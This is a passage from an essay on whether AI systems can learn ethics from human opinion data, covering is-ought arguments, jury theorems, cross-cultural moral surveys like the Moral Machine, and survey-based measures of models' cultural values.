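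Neither reason is decisive against opinion data. People often condemn cheating that they do themselves. Some of the Americans and Chinese who told interviewers that fare-dodging is never justifiable have presumably dodged a fare. Someone who would hate to have her neighbour's values might also be happy with a machine that had only the values she and her neighbour share. A year later, the same three philosophers left out the self-defeat argument in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) and called the premise "unacceptable on its face", because whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. This objection is stronger, since it concerns what people approved of as well as what they did.

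### A prejudice worked through the argument

One of Kim and colleagues' examples is a vote at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention. In 1838 the delegates decided, by 77 votes to 45, to deny Black men the right to vote. Imagine a trainer who treats this as a set of 122 moral verdicts and takes the majority label:

1. Most delegates judged that Black men should not vote.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
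3. Therefore, a machine ought to turn away a Black man who asks it to register him as a voter.

The conclusion is wrong, although it follows from the two premises. The first premise is documented, so the second must be false, at least as stated.

The trainer might amend it to "machines ought to have our values, except our prejudices". This avoids the conclusion, but the trainer then needs a way to tell prejudices from values. The votes don't provide one, because the 77 delegates presumably regarded their view as a considered judgement. The trainer might instead count more people, including the Black Pennsylvanians whose rights were at stake. That would be fairer, but fairness is a moral reason that doesn't come from the data. Counting more people might not change the result either, since Black residents were a small minority of the state.

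A third option is to leave the subject out. Kim and colleagues discuss this option for the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. Other researchers had used its results to estimate how much weight players in each region give to saving different kinds of people. If a region's people valued an ethnic minority less, a car built on their full preferences would give less weight to saving members of that minority. The game's designers could reply that none of their scenarios mentioned race. Kim and colleagues answer that the omission is itself an ethical choice, and that the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor a set of values anyone has justified. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar choice when they kept divisive topics out of ETHICS. Such choices may well be right, but whoever makes them is relying on a standard other than opinion.

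### Principles from logic, facts from data

Kim and colleagues call it *mimetic* alignment when a machine imitates human activity that reflects values, including survey answers and moral language. *Anchored* alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things that matter in themselves, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

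Many real systems combine imitation with ethical choices made by their designers, sometimes without the designers saying so. Microsoft's chatbot Tay relied on imitation alone, and it began posting racist and misogynistic messages after Twitter users sent it some. An experimental robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which worked because those pedestrians were considerate. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. The researchers in effect chose the wheelchair's ethics when they chose which pedestrians it would watch.

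Kim and colleagues want a more explicit division of labour, in which ethics supplies a test and data help to determine whether an action passes it. One of their tests is the generalisation principle. If my reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. So I must be able to believe, rationally, that my reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. In Kim and colleagues' notation, an agent a with reasons C may take action A only if

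◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The part with ∀x means that every agent x treats reasons C as justifying action A. P means that everything in the outer brackets is physically possible together, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe this.

Suppose I steal a watch because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would install better security and I could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong. The researchers could check this prediction by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft. Similarly, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to save time fails the test if a survey shows that other drivers would start ignoring sirens if every ambulance driver did this.

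Two further principles require an agent to respect other people's autonomy and, among the remaining actions, to choose one it can rationally believe will produce the most benefit overall. Popular opinion matters to the second. In some countries, drivers push into moving traffic from a side street and others make room. Elsewhere nobody expects this, and it causes accidents. A self-driving car should learn what local drivers consider acceptable, because their opinions help predict what they will do. Used this way, the Pennsylvania vote would be evidence of how white residents might react to a Black voter, but not of whether he had a right to vote.

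### People can be mistaken

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about data without the formal logic. Studying what people do or believe cannot settle what anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken. A trainer also has to decide whose judgements to collect, and whether to include people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable. Collecting more data cannot settle these questions, because the trainer must answer them before choosing the data. Preferences can also mislead, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, so a system that learns from their stated wants could learn to give them less.

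Gabriel does not infer that developers should look for the true moral theory and install it. Even someone who had found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's beliefs on the rest. He looks instead for principles that people with different values could fairly accept, and considers three ways to find them:

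- People may already agree on some principles for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since Islamic, Confucian, African and Western traditions all contain arguments for them. But the widely accepted rights mostly forbid harm, which leaves open what a machine should try to achieve.
- People could ask what they would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.
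- People could combine their views by voting, discussion or a formula. Economists have proved that every formula for ranking options from individual rankings breaks some condition that seems reasonable.

Opinion data are useful for the first of these, since surveys can help show whether an agreement exists. But the wording of an agreement can be misleading. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but their writers disagreed about what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Few of the documents came from Africa or from South and Central America.

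### Opinion as a test of morality

Researchers also use opinion data to test models, and critics make much the same objection to this use. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, consider grading a model by how closely it matches players of the Moral Machine. A good grade would show that the model agrees with those players on average, but calling the model ethical on that basis derives an "ought" from an "is".

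They add that dilemmas make poor test questions. In one famous pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first version, you can save them by pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. In the second, you can save them by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push the man. Some utilitarians would do both, because one death is better than five, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push the man and might also refuse to pull the switch. Philosophers use the pair to expose a conflict between principles, so there is no agreed answer to grade against.

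That objection is much weaker against ETHICS, which keeps only cases on which people broadly agree. LaCroix and Luccioni argue more generally that any moral benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them, and philosophers dispute both. This goes too far, because a hospital can test whether a model follows its code of conduct without believing that the code is objectively true. But the hospital cannot report the result as a measure of ethics in general. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably accept this, since they recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and state whose values they mean.

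Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that such tests treat as one. The first is predicting P(j | q, π), the probability that a population π gives judgement j on a moral question q. The second is using a moral theory T to produce a judgement on q, with a justification that follows from T. A model can have either ability without the other. For example, a model may rate fairness as highly as most people do but be unable to work out whether a fair manager should split a bonus equally or by performance. Both answers appeal to fairness but rest on different principles.

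Kierans and colleagues compared nine representative evaluations. Four, including ETHICS and the Moral Machine, mainly score agreement with human judgements, and five assess reasoning from moral theories. None of the nine had every feature the team thinks a test of moral reasoning needs, such as a shared vocabulary for the norms of each theory. One benchmark defined moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scored it with a questionnaire framework that records only which moral concerns people have.

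Better tests of this kind would not close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A model that derives perfect utilitarian verdicts has shown that it understands utilitarianism, but someone still has to argue that utilitarianism is right. The tests would be valuable anyway, because if a model gives its reasons in steps, people can find the step they reject.

### A standard that stops changing

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026; first posted December 2025) combines Hume's gap with two other problems. The first is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights between them is the correct one. The second is that a powerful AI system changes the world its values were meant for. One of Spizzirri's examples is consent, which at training time might mean that a user has explicitly approved an action. If the assistant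 later becomes part of the user's daily life and wins her trust, she may approve things she would otherwise have refused, so her explicit approval is no longer good evidence that she decided freely.

Each problem weakens the usual remedy for another. Collecting more opinions doesn't help if they conflict and nobody knows how to weight them. Keeping several values separate doesn't help for long if their meanings shift. Spizzirri's conclusion applies only to specifications that no longer respond to the process they govern. Training on human preferences or a written constitution may be good enough for a closely monitored tool, but Spizzirri considers it inadequate for an autonomous system that keeps gaining abilities.

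This is a fair warning about survey data, because most people who answered the latest available World Values Survey had not yet used a chatbot. Developers could ask people again, as OpenAI does when it revises its Model Spec. Spizzirri thinks that regular updates only replace one snapshot with a newer one, and wants systems that revise their own moral concepts through continual contact with people. But such a system could revise them for the worse, and people would need a standard to judge the revisions. Spizzirri acknowledges the danger of drift and accepts that openness does not solve Hume's problem. The paper therefore gives a good reason to keep consulting people, but a much weaker one for letting a machine's values develop freely.

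### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an intermediate position, in which human wishes set the standard but people's current opinions do not. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not his wish. Alice, the rater who wanted a patient to survive but picked the wrong medical advice, made the same kind of mistake.

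Yudkowsky extends this from facts to morals. He argues that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It should act where people's improved wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might give way to a firm and clear one held by 10%. The AI would need more agreement to steer the world towards a particular future than to prevent one. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely or call a programmer.

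The proposal is meant to allow for moral progress. People once thought slavery was normal, and Yudkowsky expects that some of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations. In the Pennsylvania vote, some delegates might have changed their minds if they had known more about the people they were excluding, and the AI, unlike a poll, would follow the changed view. The programmers would not have to list society's prejudices in advance, and their own wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

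What people would want after reflection is still a fact about people, so the proposal needs its own bridge premise that machines ought to do what we would want on reflection. This is more plausible than "machines ought to have our values", because someone who gives up a prejudice after thinking about it has rejected it by her own standards. But it isn't obviously true. Gabriel, following Hume, points out that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while still wanting to hurt others. Yudkowsky's version also includes people's wish to be better, which helps with those who have it.

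Nobody can interview an improved version of humanity. Any estimate of what it would want depends on how the programmers define the improvement, and Yudkowsky admits that they have to choose the starting definition. He also warns people against acting on what a friend "really" wants beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks the case of a superintelligent machine is different, but his advice about friends seems the safer guide for a developer working with today's models and surveys.

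### Principles need intuitions too

The argument from the Pennsylvania vote works only because readers are sure that its conclusion is wrong, and they do not deduce this from logic. When Kim and colleagues call a premise unacceptable on its face, they too rely on a moral conviction they expect others to share. So the case against opinion data itself uses moral judgements as evidence.

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought this was unavoidable. In 1930 he compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the observations on which a natural science rests. Michael and Susan Anderson later built a system that learned principles from the intuitions of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. They also argue that checking whether the ethicists are reliable would require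 valid principles from another source, and that we could then use those principles from the start.

But their own principles need checking as well. Suppose I go to the beach on a Tuesday morning because it is quiet then. If everyone who likes a quiet beach came at that time, it would be crowded and my reason would no longer hold. By the reasoning used to condemn the watch thief, my trip is unethical, which nobody believes. A defender of the principle might say I have described my reasons badly, and my real plan is to go whenever the beach happens to be quiet. That repair is sensible, but the defender looks for it only because the trip is obviously innocent.

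Formal principles therefore don't remove the need for ordinary moral judgements. Under Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, large collections of these judgements can properly be used to test principles. A principle that condemns thousands of actions that almost everyone considers harmless is probably wrong or badly stated.

### Authority instead of truth

Another reply is that majorities can be wrong about morality, but that this isn't what matters most. Huang and colleagues suggested that people may accept principles they dislike if a fair procedure produced them. So the bridge premise could be "a machine that affects people ought to follow rules they have had a fair part in making". This premise is normative, as Hume requires, and it doesn't assume that the rules are morally correct.

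Gabriel's search for fair principles is close to this, and it has an advantage over Kim and colleagues' approach, because reasonable people disagree about the generalisation principle and a company would need some right to install it in a billion people's assistants. The argument from legitimacy can also explain part of what was wrong in Pennsylvania without settling which moral theory is right, since the delegates took a right away from people who had no say in the decision.

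Most opinion datasets do not meet this condition. A worker who marks running a blender at 5am as rude is describing a norm, and an interviewee who condemns fare-dodging is judging passengers. Neither has authorised anyone to use their answer to govern a machine. The participants who helped write Huang and colleagues' public constitution came much closer, because they knew they were voting on how an AI should behave. Even a fair vote needs limits. If every adult in Pennsylvania had taken part, the majority might still have excluded Black men, and Gabriel does not think widespread support is enough to justify an oppressive practice.

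### Agreement as evidence of what is right

The last reply is that widespread agreement may be evidence of moral truth. It rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

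If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of about 65%. Larger groups do much better. But if voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and larger groups do even worse.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
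|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Moral judgements probably don't meet the conditions under which a verdict from a hundred annotators would be very strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. White Pennsylvanians in 1838 had grown up with many of the same beliefs about race, so their votes were not 122 separate pieces of evidence.

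Dietrich (2008) showed that this is hard to fix, because no single way of defining the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions about voters. A statistician can make the votes independent by considering only cases with the same shared influences. But some of those influences are misleading, and the typical voter is then more likely to be wrong than right.

A later version of the theorem allows for this. Suppose that a community's shared upbringing guides people well on 80% of moral questions, and each person is right on 70% of those. On the other 20% it misleads them, and each person is right on only 30%. One person picked at random is then right on 62% of all questions (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The majority of a very large group is right on nearly all of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it is right on about 80%. Asking many people therefore improves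 accuracy, but adding more annotators from the same community will not raise it above 80%. The remaining errors come from shared prejudices, and the majority in favor of the wrong answer may be overwhelming.

More varied annotators could help, because people with different upbringings are less likely to share a blind spot. The wide recruitment that pluralists favour would therefore also help check whether a judgement is more than a local habit. Agreement is also stronger evidence when people have nothing to gain from their answer, as Rawls required of his judges.

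The theorem also assumes that moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these need not be objective facts independent of all human opinion. They can come from a standard that a society constructed before the vote. But if "right" means whatever the majority decides, the majority cannot be wrong, and its agreement is not evidence that it found an answer that was already correct.

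### Which versions survive

None of the three replies refutes Hume's logical point, because each relies on a normative premise. The objection to "machines ought to have our values" as an unrestricted rule also holds, since the Pennsylvania vote is a clear counterexample and history contains many more. But the stronger claim that opinions have no bearing on what is right fails. People need moral judgements to test principles, and agreement among people from different backgrounds is some evidence, though weaker than one might expect from the number who agree. The hope of deriving a machine's ethics from logic alone also looks unfounded.

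Supporters of the other three views can therefore answer the objection by stating and defending a narrower bridge premise. For ETHICS and Delphi, the premise might be that people's shared verdicts on simple, familiar cases are usually right. Pluralists could say that a model should respect the values of the person it is helping, as long as it does not wrong anyone else. Those who consult the public could appeal to people's right to a say in rules that affect them. Each of these is a moral claim that someone could reasonably dispute, and the first also depends on the factual question of how many such verdicts people share.

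## How much moral common sense people share

ETHICS and Delphi depend on a large stock of everyday judgements that nearly everyone accepts, but researchers had little idea how large that stock is. Common sense is usually defined as what all sensible people know, which is circular because people count as sensible if they have common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to decide who is sensible. They treat a claim as common sense to the degree that people agree about it and know that they agree. The second condition matters because people rely on common sense when they deal with strangers. A pedestrian feels safe on the pavement because she expects drivers to know that they shouldn't drive on it.

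### Scoring a claim

In September 2022 Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 people, almost all in the United States, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had gathered 4,407 short claims from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built to teach AI common sense, and other online participants. Each person rated 50 claims picked at random, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each claim had about 23 raters on average.

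The score m of a claim combines the answers to the two questions:

m = √(c × a), where c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Here p is the share of raters who agree with the claim. The consensus c is 0 when they split evenly and 1 when they all agree with the claim or all disagree with it. The awareness a is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority is on.

For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most people to agree. So p is 0.86, c is 0.73, a is 0.95, and the claim scores 0.83. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is 0.14, and it couldn't have scored above 0.38 even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly. The median claim scored 0.70, roughly what a claim gets when 78% of raters agree with it and 88% expect others to.

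Plain statements about the physical world scored highest. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) later analyzed the same ratings and found that facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Claims about technology, natural science and geography scored well, while those about philosophy, social science and religion scored badly, according to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a reading-group presentation on the original paper by Liu (2024). People also consistently overestimate how many others agree with a religious statement, while their estimates for technical statements are almost exactly right, according to *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from CSSLab, the laboratory where Whiting and Watts work.

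This is discouraging for learning morality from consensus, since moral claims resemble the low-scoring kinds more than the high-scoring ones. But the collection is a poor sample of moral judgements. Raters classed 3,191 of the claims as normative, a label that covered any judgement, value or convention, including what to wear to the office. Many claims came from campaign emails and aphorisms, whose writers were trying to persuade or surprise. People can disagree about such claims and still agree that stealing from a friend is wrong.

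### Why the shared set shrinks

Even when individual claims score highly, people may not share a whole body of beliefs. Two people might each agree with the majority on most claims but disagree with it on different ones. Whiting and Watts therefore also looked for groups of people who gave the same answers to the same set of claims. They call this shared agreement *pq common sense*, where p is now the fraction of people in the group and q is the fraction of claims on which they all give the same answer.

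Nobody had rated all the claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones. They then chose 50 claims, including both high and low scorers, and searched the predicted answers for groups of people who matched. Liu reports that the largest group that matched on a quarter of the claims contained only about 8% of people, and that the figure for half the claims was close to zero. These numbers are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement. Whiting told the university's news service that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own" (Magubane, 2024).

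Much of this fall is arithmetic, because matching on every item of a long list is hard even when most people agree about each one. The median participant scored 79% on an individual version of the measure, which means siding with the majority on about four claims in five. If everyone did so independently for each claim, about 7% of people (0.8¹²) would side with the majority on all of 12 given claims. The actual search differed in that it could pick the claims on which people matched best, but it also required them to have the same expectations of others.

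A trainer who uses majority verdicts needs only a clear majority on each claim, which many of these claims had. People don't have to agree on the whole list. But the result does rule out a model whose verdicts everybody accepts. On claims like these, a model that always gave the majority verdict would still differ from a typical user's view about one time in five.

It is harder to say which users it would disagree with. Age, education and political leaning made little difference to a person's score, while people who were good at reading others' emotions scored higher. Political groups could still disagree, because Democrats and Republicans could have the same average score but depart from the majority on entirely different claims. Half the participants were Democrats and a quarter Republicans, so on a partisan claim the "majority" would often be the Democratic side.

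### Language models on the same test

Nguyen and colleagues gave the 4,407 claims to 35 language models and scored each model as if it were another participant. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the human participants, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. Larger models scored higher within most model families, though Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, matched one of the best versions of GPT-4.

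The more recent models were better at predicting the majority's opinion than at agreeing with it. GPT-5 correctly predicted what most people would say about 79.6% of the claims but agreed with the majority on only 71.9%, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). So it often disagreed with a majority opinion it had correctly predicted. Some of these disagreements may be pedantry rather than a failure to understand the claim. When the researchers let GPT-4o explain its answers to "People open a window when they feel hot", it sometimes disagreed because people might use a fan instead.

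The researchers also tested whether a model can predict which claims people agree on. They treated its probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees, calculated a score for each claim, and compared these scores with the human ones. The best correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores from two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60.

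Nguyen and colleagues use 0.60 as the human baseline and take it as further evidence that people vary. But it is low partly because each half had only about 12 raters per claim. By the standard statistical correction for this, a model that knew the whole population's opinions could reach about 0.87, so the models were further behind than the baseline suggests. All of them except GPT-5 came out before July 2024, and newer models may do better, but a developer could not have replaced the survey by asking one of these models what everyone agrees on.

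### Moral judgements across countries

The largest body of evidence on morality itself comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from players in 233 countries and territories. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were animals.

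*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a paper on using public attitudes in ethics, lists nine preferences revealed by players' choices, from strongest to weakest. Players preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, the law-abiding over law-breakers, people of high status over people of low status, the fit over the overweight, females over males, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for the car to stay on course rather than swerve. People all over the world shared these preferences, and the first three were the strongest everywhere.

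The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America, much of Europe and the Commonwealth. The Eastern cluster covers much of Asia, and the Southern cluster covers Central and South America along with some places once under French influence. Players in the Western cluster had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere.

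A separate mode of the same website presented classic trolley dilemmas. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 people's answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the worker there. His death is a means of saving the five, as in the footbridge case, but nobody has to push him. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

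People's willingness to sacrifice someone varied between countries. Americans were much more willing than Chinese or Japanese participants, though other Asian countries varied widely. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three dilemmas. One possible reason is that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger problem for someone who can't easily replace friends. If so, some of the difference between countries may be in what people are willing to say.

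Neither study had a representative sample. Players found the website themselves, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of those who answered the trolley dilemmas were young, college-educated men. Players' answers may be unusual even for their own countries. In most earlier research, only a minority of people said they would push the man off the bridge, but about half of these players said they would. Young graduates who play internet games in Brazil, Poland and Korea may also be more alike than their compatriots are, in which case the game exaggerates how much countries agree.

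However, evidence from societies that did not learn their morals from the internet points the same way. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, many of them small and traditional. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property. All but one of nearly a thousand passages described the behaviour as good. Ethnographers did not mention all seven in every society, and they may have noticed what they expected to see.

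### Agreeing on what matters

These findings show whether people value a thing at all, but reveal much less about what people do when two things they value conflict. Suppose a car can save either one child or two pensioners. Two players may both agree that saving more lives is better and that the young should come before the old, yet the one who cares mainly about numbers will save the pensioners and the one who cares mainly about youth will save the child.

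The same is true of Curry's list. Nearly every society approves of helping relatives and of dividing things fairly, but an official with a job to fill may have to choose between his nephew and a better candidate. Hiring the nephew counts as loyalty where people put family first and as corruption elsewhere. Similarly, Awad and colleagues point out in the trolley study that every culture forbids some killing, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve death.

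Some of morality is universal, but that part gives a model little guidance on what to do. A model could learn from it that loyalty and fairness both matter in judging the official, but not which matters more. It can learn the usual ranking from enough judged cases, as Delphi tried to do, but that ranking belongs to the people who judged them.

Some questions involve no conflict. Nothing of value favors keying a stranger's car for fun, and people everywhere would probably condemn it. How much common sense people share therefore depends partly on how often everyday questions are like this one rather than like the nephew's job. None of these studies measured that. The Moral Machine contains only conflicts, because its designers wanted dilemmas, and ETHICS contains hardly any disputed ones, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed them.

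### Differences within a country

Comparisons of national averages can give the impression that each country has its own common sense. To check this, statisticians divide the variation in people's answers into two parts and calculate

share between countries = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance of the countries' averages and W is the variance among people within the same country. If everyone in a country gave the same answer but countries differed, the share would be 100%. If every country had the same mix of opinions, it would be 0%.

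Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a module of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) with about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The questions were about attitudes to technology rather than morals, and covered AI taking jobs, riding in driverless cars and having an operation performed by a robot. Only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

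Nationality can still matter when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variance in answers. In the same survey, 43% of Finns and 82% of Filipinos were worried about jobs. The share can be small even when national majorities disagree. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of an act, with equal numbers from each, then half approve overall and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's approval rate is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total.

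| Approval in country A | Approval in country B | Share of variation between them | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 3% | Same |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | Opposite |
| 75% | 41% | 12% | Opposite |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | Opposite |

The third row uses the percentages of Chinese and American respondents who told the World Values Survey that fare-dodging is never justifiable. The last row resembles the imagined split between Indians and Americans over eating with the left hand. The first two rows have almost the same share, but a trainer could safely use one label for both countries only in the first. In the second, a single label would be unfair to one country, so the share has to be read together with the percentages.

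The calculation also counts careless or changeable answers as differences between people, so it overstates how divided each country is. Allowing for that, most moral questions in surveys are probably more like those in the second and third rows than the one in the last. Information about a person's country would help a model predict her opinion, but only a little. For fare-dodging, a model that always predicted "never justifiable" would be right about 58% of the time across the two countries. If it were given each person's country and predicted the more common answer there, it would be right about 67% of the time.

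Large countries also have regional differences. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a dataset of everyday customs in India, covers the same 515 questions in five regions, with festivals and rituals the largest subject. It includes an answer for a region only if people there reached a consensus. It has 1,630 of a possible 2,575 regional answers, so in more than a third of cases people in the same region apparently didn't agree enough. The questions are about customs rather than morals, and some of the disagreement may come from people not knowing what their neighbours do at a festival. But there is often no single Indian answer to these questions for a model to learn.

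### What each view can use

People share moral judgements that a model could learn, some of them nearly universal, and the Indian workers' close match with the ETHICS labels suggests that people in different countries judge simple, one-sided cases alike. But researchers who favour this approach lack evidence that such cases make up most of what people will ask a model. They can always produce a corpus on which people agree by filtering for agreement, and the size of that corpus doesn't show how much was left out.

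Countries weigh the same values differently, as pluralists say, and one set of weights would misrepresent many of them. But the evidence doesn't favour the country-specific models that some pluralists have built. If most disagreement is among people in the same country, a model tuned to a national average will still predict a user's values poorly, though slightly better than one set of weights for everyone would. The evidence supports steering models by the individual user, or at least by something more informative than nationality.

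People can hold the same values but rank them differently, which helps explain why participants in public consultations on written principles agreed more readily on broad principles than on precise ones. Those running a consultation would learn more by asking what a chatbot should do when two popular principles conflict, and by accepting that people will disagree on the answers.

Players of the Moral Machine game around the world showed weak preferences for sparing people of high status over people of low status, and fit people over overweight people. Few people would defend a car that chose this way, and probably few players would either if asked directly. The game gave them no way to say that status should not count, except by choosing inconsistently. Whatever the explanation, these results support critics of opinion data, because a preference can be shared across the world and still be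 a prejudice. This matters for the researchers who later built voting systems on these data.

### A study that could settle it

Whiting and Watts told Magubane that a global version of their work would be a logical next step. Such a study could settle how much moral common sense people share only if nobody had selected its cases for agreement or controversy. Researchers could ask people in each country to write down the moral questions they faced during a week, then draw a random sample. Representative groups of several hundred adults per country would judge each case, predict what others would say, and judge some cases again a month later. Researchers could use the repeated judgments to distinguish real disagreement between people from individuals changing their answers.

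Three results are possible for each case. Large majorities in nearly every country may give the same verdict, so a model could learn one answer. Large majorities may give opposite verdicts in different countries, which would justify national or regional versions. Or people may be divided within most countries, so no single version would be right for a whole population. Developers could use the proportions of these results to judge how many cases each approach can handle. I expect all three to be common, and the third to be more common than builders of national models assume.

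The closest existing data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate different behaviours are in different situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses these data to test AI models. In an average society, about 70% of the respondents were students, and the average age was 28. However, on three values that the study shares with the World and European surveys, its national averages correlated with those of representative samples at 0.73 to 0.85. These correlations are high enough for a first estimate of how many everyday norms fall into each of the three groups, though norms about behaviour at a job interview or on a bus cover only the mildest part of morality.

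## Whether survey tests measure a model's cultural values

Researchers who report that a model leans Western, or that they have corrected the lean, have usually tested it with a questionnaire written for people. Much of the pluralists' case depends on such tests. A person who tells an interviewer that abortion is never justifiable probably held that opinion before the interview and will still hold it next week. We can't assume the same of a language model, which may answer differently if the options are reordered.

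### From answers to a distance

The researcher turns each survey question into a multiple-choice prompt and finds the distribution of the model's answers. If she can see the model's probabilities, she rescales those for "A", "B", "C" and "D" to add up to 100%. Otherwise she asks the question many times and counts the answers. For each country, she measures the distance between the model's distribution and the country's, then averages it over all the questions. The model most resembles the country with the smallest average distance.

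The Wasserstein distance is a common way to compare answers to questions with ordered options, such as how proud people are of their nationality. It is the least average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

| | Very proud | Quite proud | Not very proud | Not at all proud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Model | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |

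To turn the country's answers into the model's, you have to move 30% of them one step, from "very" to "quite", and 10% two steps, from "very" to "not very". The distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The largest possible distance is 3, when every answer has to move from one end to the other, so researchers divide by 3 and get 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, another common choice, compares the distributions option by option and ignores their order. It gives 0.39 for the same example, so scores from different measures aren't comparable. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) explains that if everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", a measure that ignores order would rate a model that always answered "a fair amount" no better than one that always answered "not at all".

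### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research polls of Americans. They gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models fine-tuned on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one of them assigned a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden. All the models were poor matches for Mormons, widowed people and people over 65. Generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

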